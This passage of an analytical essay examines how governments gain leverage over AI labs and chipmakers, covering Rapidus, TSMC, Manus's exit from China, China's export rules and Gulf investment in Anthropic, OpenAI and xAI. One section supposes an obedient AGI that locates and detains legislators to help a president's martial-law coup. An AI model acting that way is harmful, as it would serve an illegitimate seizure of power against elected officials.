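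The weakness of this arrangement is that the government could help cause the trouble that gives it control. Rapidus needs more than 7 trillion yen and had received about 2.4 trillion in state research support by June. Tuoi Tre News' *Japan govt to invest 400bn yen more in Rapidus* (2026) reports plans to invest another 400 billion yen by fiscal 2029. Nothing suggests Japan intends to misuse this dependence, but a less scrupulous government could withhold money and then convert its shares, much as South Korea cut off Kukje's loans before breaking it up.

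Japan's support for AI developers gives the state less control. The industry ministry pays part of the computing costs of developers it selects, including Preferred Networks and Sakana AI, but this doesn't give it votes in the companies. Japan budgeted about 1.23 trillion yen for advanced chips and AI in the fiscal year from April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus secures $1.7 billion from Japan’s government and private investors*.

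When TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips, started in 1987, a Taiwanese government fund provided about 48% of its capital, and a state research institute supplied technology and staff. The fund now holds about 6% and has one seat on the board. The government has stronger powers over TSMC through laws on exports and foreign investment than through this stake, and it has tried to keep the company's newest manufacturing processes in Taiwan.

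| Partnership | What the government can decide | What it leaves to the company |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea's model contest | Entry rules, scoring and who gets public chips | Ownership, management and whether to take part |
| Rapidus | Vetoes on key decisions; majority control in financial trouble | Everyday management |
| Japanese model developers | Which projects get subsidised computing | Ownership and management |
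| TSMC | One board seat; approval of sensitive exports and large foreign investments | Most business decisions |

Other things besides these rights can influence a company. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in 2020 because of American export rules, which applied to TSMC because its factories use American technology. Taiwan didn't add Huawei to its own export control list until 2025. The American government therefore had more influence over one of TSMC's most important decisions about a customer than Taiwan's government, which helped create the company.

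### Refusing a close partner

Companies can stay out of South Korea's AI contest, though turning down support is easier than refusing an order. When the ministry offered eliminated teams a second chance in January, Naver Cloud and NC AI declined, as did Kakao, which had missed the original shortlist, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea’s homegrown AI model race moves ahead with three firms* (2026).

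Kakao had also refused a more serious demand in October 2014, when it said it would stop carrying out wiretap warrants after reports of government surveillance drove users of its messaging service to a foreign rival. About a year later, it agreed to cooperate under new privacy rules. Prosecutors then charged its former co-chief executive with failing to stop users sharing sexual images of children. They denied that the charge was retaliation, and a court later acquitted him. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that messages Kakao had collected under earlier wiretap warrants could not be used as evidence.

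Close ties between a state and its companies can therefore coexist with refusal and legal redress, but none of these three countries controls a leading frontier lab. The South Korean ministry ranked Motif's model tenth in the world and called it the best outside the United States and China. As in the Anthropic dispute, a government can tolerate a refusal more easily when it can buy a good model elsewhere.

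### The night of martial law

At about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, President Yoon declared martial law on television. A military decree banned all political activity, including the National Assembly's, and put the media under military control. Troops and police went to the Assembly, where legislators climbed over the fence and staff blocked doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m. the 190 members who had got inside voted unanimously to end martial law. The constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all 300 members demand it, and Yoon did so about three and a half hours later.

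We can only guess what Yoon could have done with a partnered AI system. There is no sign that he planned to use one, and the model contest began only after he had left office. One of today's South Korean models probably wouldn't have saved him, because it could have searched messages or written propaganda, but police and soldiers would still have had to stop the legislators.

An obedient AGI with access to phone networks, cameras and armed robots might have changed the result by finding legislators within seconds and sending the robots to stop them. The motion needed 151 votes, so it would have failed if Yoon had kept out 40 of the 190 legislators. A deputy head of the intelligence service testified that Yoon had told him to round people up and that a military commander had then asked him to help locate politicians on a list, but he didn't help. A colonel testified that he had received an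 order to drag legislators out of the Assembly and had told the troops following him not to cross the bridge leading to it. Yoon denied ordering the arrest or removal of legislators.

Private ownership of the AGI would have offered little legal protection that night. No court could have heard a company's objection in time, and South Korea's martial law act allows the military to requisition property. But a company that stalled for even three hours might have given the Assembly time to vote. A short delay is much more useful against a president attempting a coup than against an established autocrat, because other institutions can still remove the president.

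The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him in April 2025. In February 2026 a Seoul court sentenced him to life imprisonment for leading an insurrection. The Constitutional Court said the Assembly had been able to vote quickly because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders passively. An AGI that replaced those soldiers and police would have removed part of that protection.

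A country could try to replace it by locking the executive out of its AGI whenever the president declares martial law, until the legislature votes to restore access. The lock would have to work without anyone's help during the emergency. If the Assembly's speaker had to enter a code, the president could arrest him first. The speaker was reportedly on the list of politicians to be found that night.

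## Can AI founders and firms escape state control by moving abroad?

A company that expects a demand it can't refuse could leave the country before the demand comes. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman divided people's responses to bad treatment by an organisation or a state into exit, which means leaving, and voice, which means complaining and pressing for change. Anthropic used voice when it sued the American government. Officials have more reason to listen to someone who could leave, but exit can also weaken voice, because the most vocal people often leave first. Hirschman noted that Latin American rulers had long encouraged their critics to go into exile.

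Whether a firm's threat to leave restrains a government depends partly on the firm's chance of getting out. Suppose, for illustration, that the government gains 10 if the firm obeys a demand and loses 30 if the firm leaves instead. If the firm has a 50% chance of getting out, the demand has an expected value of 5 − 15 = −10, so the government does better not to make it. The demand becomes worth making once that chance falls below 25%.

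The government can therefore moderate its demands or make leaving harder. If exit bans and export controls reduce the firm's chance of leaving to 5%, the demand is worth 9.5 − 1.5 = 8, so the controls are worthwhile if they cost less than 8. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961, after losing about a sixth of its people. AGI would greatly increase both what the government gains if the firm obeys and what it loses if the firm leaves, while stopping a few hundred engineers at the airport would cost about the same as before. The threat to leave probably protects an ordinary software company better than it would protect a lab close to AGI.

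### How Manus left China and came back

Manus is an AI agent that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. Butterfly Effect, the start-up behind it, began in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It launched Manus in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore that July. The Chinese state media outlet Global Times reports in *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* that the company cut its Chinese team to a core of technical staff and stopped serving users in China. *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up* reports that by the end of the year the company's revenue was running at $100 million a year and growing by 20% a month.

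On 29 December 2025 Meta, the American owner of Facebook, announced that it was buying Manus for about $2 billion, and it began building Manus's technology into its own services. Both companies were foreign to China on paper, but China's top planning agency opened a security review in January, and the authorities reportedly barred two of Manus's founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, from leaving China. On 27 April the agency prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to withdraw from it. OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026) notes that the order was one line long and didn't name Meta.

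Zhou (2026), a lawyer in Beijing, explains the likely legal reasoning in *The Meta-Manus deal*. China's rules on foreign investment cover indirect purchases of businesses with important technology, and officials look at where the technology, engineers and data came from, wherever the holding company is based. Zhou thinks officials saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to evade Chinese regulation. This account is partly inference, since the published order included no reasons.

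Zhou compares the Chinese review to the American committee that screens foreign investment, and both do have broad discretion to block deals. But in 2014 an American appeals court held that a Chinese-owned company was entitled to see and answer the unclassified evidence against it, and the American committee doesn't stop founders from leaving the country while it investigates.

Tencent and two other earlier investors bought Manus back from Meta for $2 billion, and it became independent again on 1 September, according to Caixin's *Manus正式恢复独立运营 创始团队重新掌舵* (2026). Singapore didn't contest the order. It said that nobody had broken its laws and that it respected other countries' security concerns.

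In October Manus raised more than $500 million at a $4 billion valuation, with a Chinese private equity firm as one of the two lead investors. Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* cites people familiar with the matter as saying that the authorities had lifted both exit bans and that Chinese investors now dominated the company's ownership. Manus kept its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it was advertising at the time were in Beijing, and it was building a product for the Chinese market.

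The founders fared far better than Khodorkovsky or Jack Ma. The case shows that China could reverse a finished sale between two companies based abroad. Stefanie Kam, a researcher in Singapore, told Lianhe Zaobao that Beijing had objected to the American buyer and not to Manus's business, so the case doesn't show that China could have made a company in Singapore hand over its technology. China's strongest leverage was probably the two founders' presence in the country, though Meta also had its own reasons to comply, since it earns billions of dollars from Chinese advertisers.

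Reversing the sale couldn't remove what Meta's engineers had learned during their months of access to the technology. This mattered less because Manus relied on other companies' models and had no large model of its own. If Manus had owned an AGI and Meta had kept a copy of the parameters, reversing the sale would have achieved very little. To keep an AGI at home, a government would have to act before the transfer, and most of China's newer controls apply at that stage.

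### China's newer controls

| Control | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Travel approval | Foreign trips by selected founders, researchers and executives at private AI firms | Reported in May 2026 from unnamed sources; no published rule |
| Limits on foreign money and model access | Who may fund AI start-ups, and foreigners' use of the strongest models | Some firms told in April to seek clearance for American capital; wider limits reportedly under discussion in July |
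| Export registration | Transfers of the listed technologies, including open releases | In force since 16 October 2026 |
| Export bans and licences | 23 AI technologies: 6 banned from export and 17 needing a licence | Still a draft on 20 November 2026 |

State-owned firms in China have long held the passports of senior staff. The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms* reports that the new travel restrictions cover people at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, and that officials choose them for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but didn't always need permission.

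These restrictions may push ambitious engineers to leave China earlier in their careers, before officials notice them, and may lead others to stay abroad for good. The AI researcher Toby Walsh joked to ACS, Australia's computing society, that returning to China might now be a one-way journey.

The proposed export controls would require a licence to export a large model's core technology, including its parameters and source code. The controls would cover a model if its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations, it had at least two trillion parameters, or it ranked in the world's top ten in certain capabilities, according to Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026).

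No Chinese model had reached the first threshold by 20 October, and the largest training runs had used about a fifth of that amount, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Four models had passed the second. The draft doesn't say whose rankings count for the third, so officials could apply it to almost any leading lab, and an AGI would surely qualify.

Companies must already register before they transfer any of the listed technologies, license them for use abroad or put technology in China under a foreign owner. ChinaTalk argues that this last requirement effectively codifies the Manus decision, and that moving a company's headquarters would no longer put it beyond Chinese jurisdiction. That claim may be slightly overstated for a company that has already moved everything abroad, since the wording refers to technology in China. But such a company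 would probably have had to register when it first sent the technology to its foreign office. Officials would then learn of a departure as it began, rather than months later from the buyer's announcement.

DeepSeek and MiniMax both registered within a week and completed the procedures for open release and overseas use, according to a social media account linked to state television. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) called this approval, but registration is not the same as a licence. MiniMax confirmed only that it had completed registration for some recent and forthcoming models, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. There is no sign yet that Beijing is using the process to stop ordinary open releases.

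### Serving a model and transferring it

When people use a model online, they get answers to their questions, but the model's parameters stay on the developer's computers. Anyone who receives the parameters can run, change and copy the model without the developer.

The Chinese draft depends on this difference. In answers published by ITHome, the commerce ministry says the test is whether restricted technology moves out of China. A company wouldn't need a licence to let foreign customers keep using a restricted model through an app, a website or a programming interface. Small versions that run on a phone would also be exempt. Installing the full model on computers abroad would count as an export. *技术出口目录修订* (Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026) adds that this holds even if the Chinese company owns those computers and keeps all the intellectual property, though the licence could then be automatic.

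A lab can therefore sell to the whole world while its data centers and staff remain within its home government's reach. If DeepSeek earned all its revenue abroad but ran its models in Inner Mongolia, Beijing could still cut off its electricity and question its engineers.

Open releases transfer a model's parameters, but the draft would give them automatic licences and exempt technology that is already public. Publishing a model still doesn't free the people who made it, and officials could stop issuing automatic licences if a lab wanted to publish an AGI. Some companies are already publishing less. *China’s top AI firms limit cyber capabilities in latest models*, in The Business Times, reports that in November Alibaba released its latest flagship model without the parameters, and links the industry's new caution to government signals about cyberattacks. Alibaba may also have wanted to charge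 for the model.

### Two departures from Russia

Arkady Volozh now runs Nebius from Amsterdam. Nebius is the small part of Yandex left outside Russia after the 2024 sale. It kept a data centre in Finland and rents computing power to AI developers, but it lost the search engine, the Yandex brand and tens of millions of Russian users. The Kremlin had to approve even this partial exit.

Other governments now have more influence over Nebius than Russia does. The European Union sanctioned Volozh in June 2022 over Yandex's role in promoting state media, and he resigned as Yandex's chief executive. He publicly condemned the invasion of Ukraine in August 2023, and the EU lifted the sanctions on him in March 2024. Nebius also depends on American customers and on Nvidia chips, whose export the US government controls. In September 2025 it signed a contract worth at least $17.4 billion to supply Microsoft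 from a data centre in New Jersey.

When Pavel Durov left Russia, he left VKontakte and its users behind but kept Telegram, a messaging service he had co-founded. Telegram had few employees and kept its servers abroad. In 2018 Russia ordered internet providers to block it because it wouldn't give the security service its encryption keys. The block worked badly, and Russia dropped it two years later. Moving abroad had apparently given Durov the power to refuse the state's demands, which he had lacked at home.

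By then Durov had settled in Dubai, and in 2021 he became a French citizen. French police arrested him at an airport near Paris in August 2024. Prosecutors accused him of refusing to cooperate with investigators and of complicity in crimes committed on Telegram, including drug sales and the sharing of child abuse images. He denied wrongdoing. A judge released him on €5 million bail but ordered him to stay in France, a restriction the courts relaxed in 2025. Less than a month after his arrest, Telegram said it would respond to valid legal requests by giving the authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules.

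France had a much better legal case than Russia did when it demanded protesters' data, and Durov could challenge France's case before independent judges. But both governments gained influence over the company by pressuring its founder. Russia still has some influence because it can cut Telegram off from Russian users, and in February 2026 it began slowing the service again.

A frontier AI lab would be harder to move abroad than a messaging service like Telegram, which can run on ordinary rented servers and switch supplier in days. The lab needs a great many scarce chips in buildings with a large power supply, and few countries can offer them.

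### What a lab could take with it

A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes, which would fit on a portable drive or could be sent over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. The source code is much smaller. Founders and engineers can leave quickly if nobody stops them at the border, and investors can fund a company abroad as easily as at home unless their own government forbids it.

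Most of the rest of a lab has to stay behind. A data centre takes years to replace, and a licence to operate in one country isn't valid in another. Manus gave up its Chinese users when it moved. Employees may have parents or children who can't or won't leave, and the Chinese authorities have put pressure on the relatives of exiled critics. A lab might get its best model out overnight but then have too few chips to improve it, or lack half the people who understood it.

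A Chinese lab that found chips abroad would also face US restrictions. In November, Washington restricted Chinese firms' remote use of advanced chips in other countries' data centres. CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* cites an estimate that such access could have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. The same month, the United States put an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore on an export blacklist, citing a risk that it would divert chips. The listing gave no details of any violation, and Alibaba denies one, according to Global Times' *Alibaba rejects US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary*. A lab that had really broken with Beijing might persuade Washington to treat it differently, but it would then depend on Washington's goodwill.

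Moving therefore lowers the old government's chance of capturing the firm and gives a new government a chance of its own. In the earlier figures for a single-party autocracy, the state capture probability, k, was 0.9 and private control had a risk of 0.47. Suppose a lab moves from there to a liberal democracy, and its old government's chance of taking control falls to 0.4. Where the old government fails, the new one takes control 30% of the time. Some government then ends up in control 58% of the time (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3). With the same invented risks as before, 0.50 for the autocracy, 0.05 for the liberal democracy and 0.20 for the firm:

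Risk after moving = 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.05 + 0.42 × 0.20 = 0.293

The risk falls by more than a third because the new government is much less dangerous than the old one, even though k for the two governments together is still above one half. If the lab moved instead to an autocracy as dangerous as the one it left, and the new government could take control 90% of the time when the old one failed, the risk would be 0.482, slightly higher than if the lab stayed. For a founder choosing between Amsterdam and Dubai, how dangerous each government is and how likely it is to take control matter more than the tax rate.

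The calculation covers only the AGI that the lab takes with it. The old government may have kept a copy, and the founders, who were the people most likely to object to how it uses the system, have left. China also has many other developers, so losing one might delay Beijing by only a few months, and officials would probably guard the remaining labs more closely.

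## What influence do autocracies gain by investing in Western AI labs?

An autocracy with no leading AI lab can buy part of one abroad. Government-controlled investment money, much of it from the Persian Gulf monarchies, has helped to fund OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. These governments can't send police into a lab in San Francisco, so their influence depends on the voting rights and information they get as investors, and on their ability to withhold further funding.

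### What the Gulf states own

MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has invested in all three labs. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded MGX (Varghese, 2026, *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain*). Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed chairs both MGX and G42. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) is Qatar's sovereign fund. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the Public Investment Fund and Humain, the AI company the fund set up in 2025. The UAE, Qatar and Saudi Arabia are all closed autocracies.

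Labs usually announce who joined a funding round and how much it raised, but not what each investor paid. QIA confirmed its first investment in Anthropic without giving the amount (Maceda, *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*), and it invested again in 2026 (Zawya, *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round*). Fitzgerald (2026) follows MGX through that year's rounds in *Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO*.

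| Date | Lab | State-linked investor | Total raised | Investor's own amount | Reported votes or board seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | ATIC Third (Abu Dhabi) | Sale of existing shares | About $500 million | Shares without votes |
| October 2024 | OpenAI | MGX | $6.6 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
| December 2024 | xAI | MGX, QIA | $6 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
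| September 2025 | Anthropic | QIA | $13 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
| January 2026 | xAI | MGX, QIA, Humain | $20 billion | Humain: $3 billion; others undisclosed | None reported |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | MGX (a co-leader), QIA | $30 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | MGX (a co-leader) | $122 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | MGX, QIA | $65 billion | Undisclosed | None reported |
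| November 2026 | Anthropic | MGX | $81.3 billion, in a public offering | Undisclosed | One vote per share |

The investors in xAI now own shares in SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. Musk controls most of SpaceX's votes.

Fitzgerald estimates MGX's gain on Anthropic at about $20 billion. That is 1% of Anthropic's value of roughly $2 trillion on its first day of trading, so MGX probably owns a little more than 1% of the company.

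Private investors from the Gulf also hold shares. Hussain Sajwani, a Dubai property developer, bought $50 million of Anthropic shares in 2024 and now values his holding at $3 billion, according to Gulf News' *How a late-night call made Sajwani $3b on Anthropic*. A private business owner in Dubai would still find it hard to refuse his rulers if they asked what he knew.

### Amodei's message to his staff

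In July 2025 WIRED obtained a message in which Dario Amodei told Anthropic's employees that the company would seek money from the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. According to Liberal.gr's *Anthropic*, a Greek report on the message, he chose to seek it mainly because he thought that the Middle East had $100 billion or more to invest and that Anthropic would find it much harder to stay at the frontier without that money.

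He admitted that the investments would probably enrich dictators and said he wasn't happy about it, but he thought it would be hard to run a business on the principle that no bad person should ever profit from its success. He also expected people to call him a hypocrite. In an essay the year before, he had written that democracies should set the terms on which powerful AI enters the world. In 2024, when the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange FTX was selling its Anthropic shares, Anthropic had also refused Saudi money on national security grounds. An Emirati company, ATIC Third, bought most of the shares.

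Amodei distinguished between taking money from authoritarian governments and letting them control the AI supply chain, including the data centres that train and run models. He thought they could use that control to dominate others militarily or to pressure democracies. Anthropic would therefore seek only a limited, purely financial investment.

Amodei also saw a danger in purely financial investment. In a passage WIRED published, he wrote that the implicit promise of money in later rounds could give investors some soft power and make their other requests harder to resist. He proposed finding out how much Anthropic could raise without agreeing to such requests, and refusing them if they came. His warning is good evidence that the danger is real, because he wanted the money and had no reason to exaggerate its drawbacks. But he was only predicting this pressure, and his proposed safeguard relied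 on his own resolve to refuse.

### Votes, board seats and information

The labs and their investors say these stakes are passive. A person familiar with the deal told Semafor that QIA chose Anthropic because it saw the company as a leader in business AI and coding (*Qatar invests in Anthropic's record $13B funding round*, 2025). On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure" (*Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, Hindustan Times).

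Anthropic's voting rules support the claim. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders hold a single share with 50.1% of the vote on general matters. A separate trust, whose members have no financial stake, elects a majority of the directors, which The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) puts at four of seven. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, but outside shareholders can't. MGX would lose a vote against the founders even if every other public shareholder joined it.

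OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's whole board. Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check* reports that OpenAI filed its listing papers confidentially in June, so less is known about what it has promised particular investors.

A board seat can matter more than a small block of votes, since directors hear about plans early and can argue against them. MGX has one at TikTok's American joint venture, where it owns 15%, but nobody has reported that it has one at an AI lab. In *The Sovereign Wealth Fund Discount* (2015), the economists Bernardo Bortolotti, Veljko Fotak and William Megginson found that listed companies' share prices rose less after sovereign funds bought shares than after comparable private purchases. The shortfall was larger when the fund took a board seat, which suggests that other investors expected political interference.

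An investor without a board seat can still negotiate for regular accounts, budgets and forecasts. These might show how much computing power a lab planned to buy and when, though they wouldn't include a model's parameters. MGX could compare such plans across rival labs, and it shares a chairman with G42, which develops AI itself. A government that learned early that a lab expected to reach AGI would have more time to prepare to buy more shares or steal the model. Private financial reports from Anthropic are less useful now that it has to publish its accounts.

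### The power to withhold the next investment

Investors without enough votes to control a company can still refuse to invest again. Anthropic looks fairly safe from this for now. By the end of June it had raised $141 billion and had about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments, as thezvi points out. With the proceeds of the public offering and a private sale of shares to technology companies, it should now have about $237 billion, more than three times the $69.8 billion it must pay within 12 months under existing purchase and lease commitments. But those commitments total $895.4 billion, according to The Tech Portal, so Anthropic will need enormous revenue or more outside money in later years.

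OpenAI has depended on MGX more often. Varghese reports that the March round was the fifth time MGX had added to its stake.

An investor's influence depends on how easily the lab could replace its money. Suppose a lab is raising $30 billion and a Gulf fund offers $3 billion of it on condition that the lab drops a restriction on surveillance. If the lab refuses, other investors supply the $3 billion, but everyone pays 5% less per share. To raise the same total, the lab has to issue extra shares that would have been worth almost $1.6 billion at the original price. A rich lab could accept that cost. If nobody else would supply the $3 billion, the lab would have to cut its spending on chips while its rivals took the fund's money.

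### Stargate UAE

Stargate UAE is a one-gigawatt data centre that G42 is building in Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and the American software company Oracle to operate. It is part of a planned five-gigawatt campus. Gulf News' *How the Gulf is shaping the future of artificial intelligence* calls it OpenAI's first large data centre campus outside the United States. The article is promotional, but it is right that the Gulf can offer land, energy and fast official decisions as well as money. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI signed four more agreements with Abu Dhabi government bodies and companies, and Crown Prince Khaled attended the signing.

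An investor can only refuse to give more money, but the government that hosts a data centre can interrupt work already under way. Abu Dhabi could cut the electricity, delay permits or stop staff from leaving the country. OpenAI said in late 2025 that it had committed to about 30 gigawatts of computing power, so one gigawatt is about 3% of that. Losing one gigawatt would be expensive but probably not enough to make OpenAI obey. The whole five-gigawatt campus would be much harder to do without.

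A supplier can have a lot of influence over an AI lab without holding votes, as Amazon and Google do with Anthropic. They will own 14.7% and 13.7% of the company, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), and their shares generally carry no votes. But Anthropic has agreed to buy more than $100 billion of cloud computing from each of them, and would struggle to run Claude if either stopped providing it. Anthropic could sue them before an independent judge, while OpenAI would have much less protection in a dispute with Abu Dhabi's ruling family.

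Theft would be a greater danger than interruption if OpenAI ran an AGI in Abu Dhabi. The AGI's parameters would be on machines in a building that Emirati police could enter. OpenAI and Oracle can encrypt the parameters and normally control who enters, but these protections might not hold if a government had months alone with the machines. OpenAI could avoid the problem by keeping its strongest models elsewhere, but it would then lose some of the computing capacity it went to Abu Dhabi to get.

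Washington could stop new chip deliveries to G42 if Abu Dhabi misbehaved, but it couldn't easily recover chips already installed or a model that someone had copied.

### What American investment review covers

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) can review any deal that could give a foreign investor control of an American business. Control means the power to decide important matters, whether or not the investor uses it. The rules set no minimum stake for control, but they exempt a holding of 10% or less of the votes if the investor is purely passive.

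Under a 2018 law, CFIUS can also review smaller stakes in companies with critical technology, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, which probably include frontier labs. These reviews apply only if the stake comes with a board or observer seat, access to non-public technical information, or a say in important decisions about the technology or data. A fund that gets none of these can buy billions of dollars in shares without a review. A February 2025 presidential memorandum welcomed such passive investment and promised faster reviews for investors from allied countries.

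CFIUS has sometimes acted against Gulf investors. Bloomberg reported in 2023 that CFIUS had made a Saudi Aramco fund sell its shares in Rain AI, a chip start-up. In 2024 CFIUS reviewed G42's planned stake in Cerebras, another American chip company. The companies changed the deal so that G42's shares would carry no votes, and CFIUS cleared it in March 2025. But the change did not reduce Cerebras's dependence on G42, which had provided 87% of its revenue in the first half of 2024.

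The same gap exists for AI labs. CFIUS doesn't review whether a lab hopes to raise more money from the same fund. It also doesn't review an agreement to rent computers in Abu Dhabi, because the data centre isn't an American business. Export controls apply instead, and the Commerce Department can attach security conditions to chip licences.

### Gulf money and the president's businesses

Officials who answer to President Trump make all these decisions, and Gulf governments have done business with his family. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2026 that a company backed by Sheikh Tahnoun had agreed to buy 49% of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's cryptocurrency company, for $500 million. The president's son Eric signed the agreement four days before the January 2025 inauguration, and about $187 million of the first payment went to Trump family entities. The president said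 he didn't know about the deal and that his family handled such matters.

MGX then used World Liberty's digital currency to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. World Liberty can earn interest on the money backing the currency, which would be $80 million a year at 4% for as long as Binance held the currency. The announcement came on 1 May 2025, two weeks before Trump and the Emirati president unveiled the plan for the Abu Dhabi campus, which needed American approval for its chips. The New York Times investigated both deals that September and reported no evidence that one was explicitly a condition of the other.

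Qatar's government gave the Defense Department a Boeing 747 worth about $400 million for the president's use. Qatari Diar, a property company that QIA owns, agreed in 2025 to develop a golf resort under the Trump name. Sajwani, whose company built a Trump golf course in Dubai, appeared with Trump in January 2025 to announce a $20 billion investment in American data centres, Gulf News reports.

These dealings make it harder to trust a review that finds no danger. The president can dismiss the treasury and commerce secretaries and makes the final decision to block an investment, and courts can examine little beyond whether the investor got a fair procedure. Still, the dealings don't prove that anyone bought a favourable decision. There were ordinary reasons to approve the Abu Dhabi campus, including keeping the Emirates from turning to Huawei. CFIUS may have had no jurisdiction over most of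 the lab investments, in which case it didn't need to be lenient. The conflict of interest probably matters most for chip exports, because the Gulf states want far more chips than they have.

### Has an investor directed a lab?

No public evidence shows that a Gulf investor has changed what OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI trained, released or refused to do. Evidence of such influence might be a message from an investor asking for a change, or testimony from an employee who saw a project stop after an investor called, but the size of a shareholding isn't enough to show it.

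The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because investors may influence a lab without asking for anything. An executive who expects to need money next year can avoid criticising a government or decide not to investigate how its police use a model. Even that executive might not be sure whether the investor affected the decision.

A government can also get what it wants from a company without investing in it. In 2014 and 2015 Saudi Arabia recruited two Twitter employees, one of whom looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. A jury convicted the other in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent. At the time of the spying, a Saudi prince was one of Twitter's largest shareholders, but prosecutors didn't allege that his stake had helped. A government that wanted an AGI's parameters might likewise gain more by bribing an engineer than by buying 1% of the company.

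Private control in a liberal democracy had a risk of 0.074 in the invented figures used earlier. If a foreign autocracy had a 2% chance of gaining control of the firm's AGI, and its control carried a risk of 0.50, the total risk would rise to about 0.083 (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.074). Non-voting shares might give the autocracy much less than a 2% chance, while a data centre on its territory that held the AGI's parameters could give it much more. A government lab that rented the same data centre would run the same risk.
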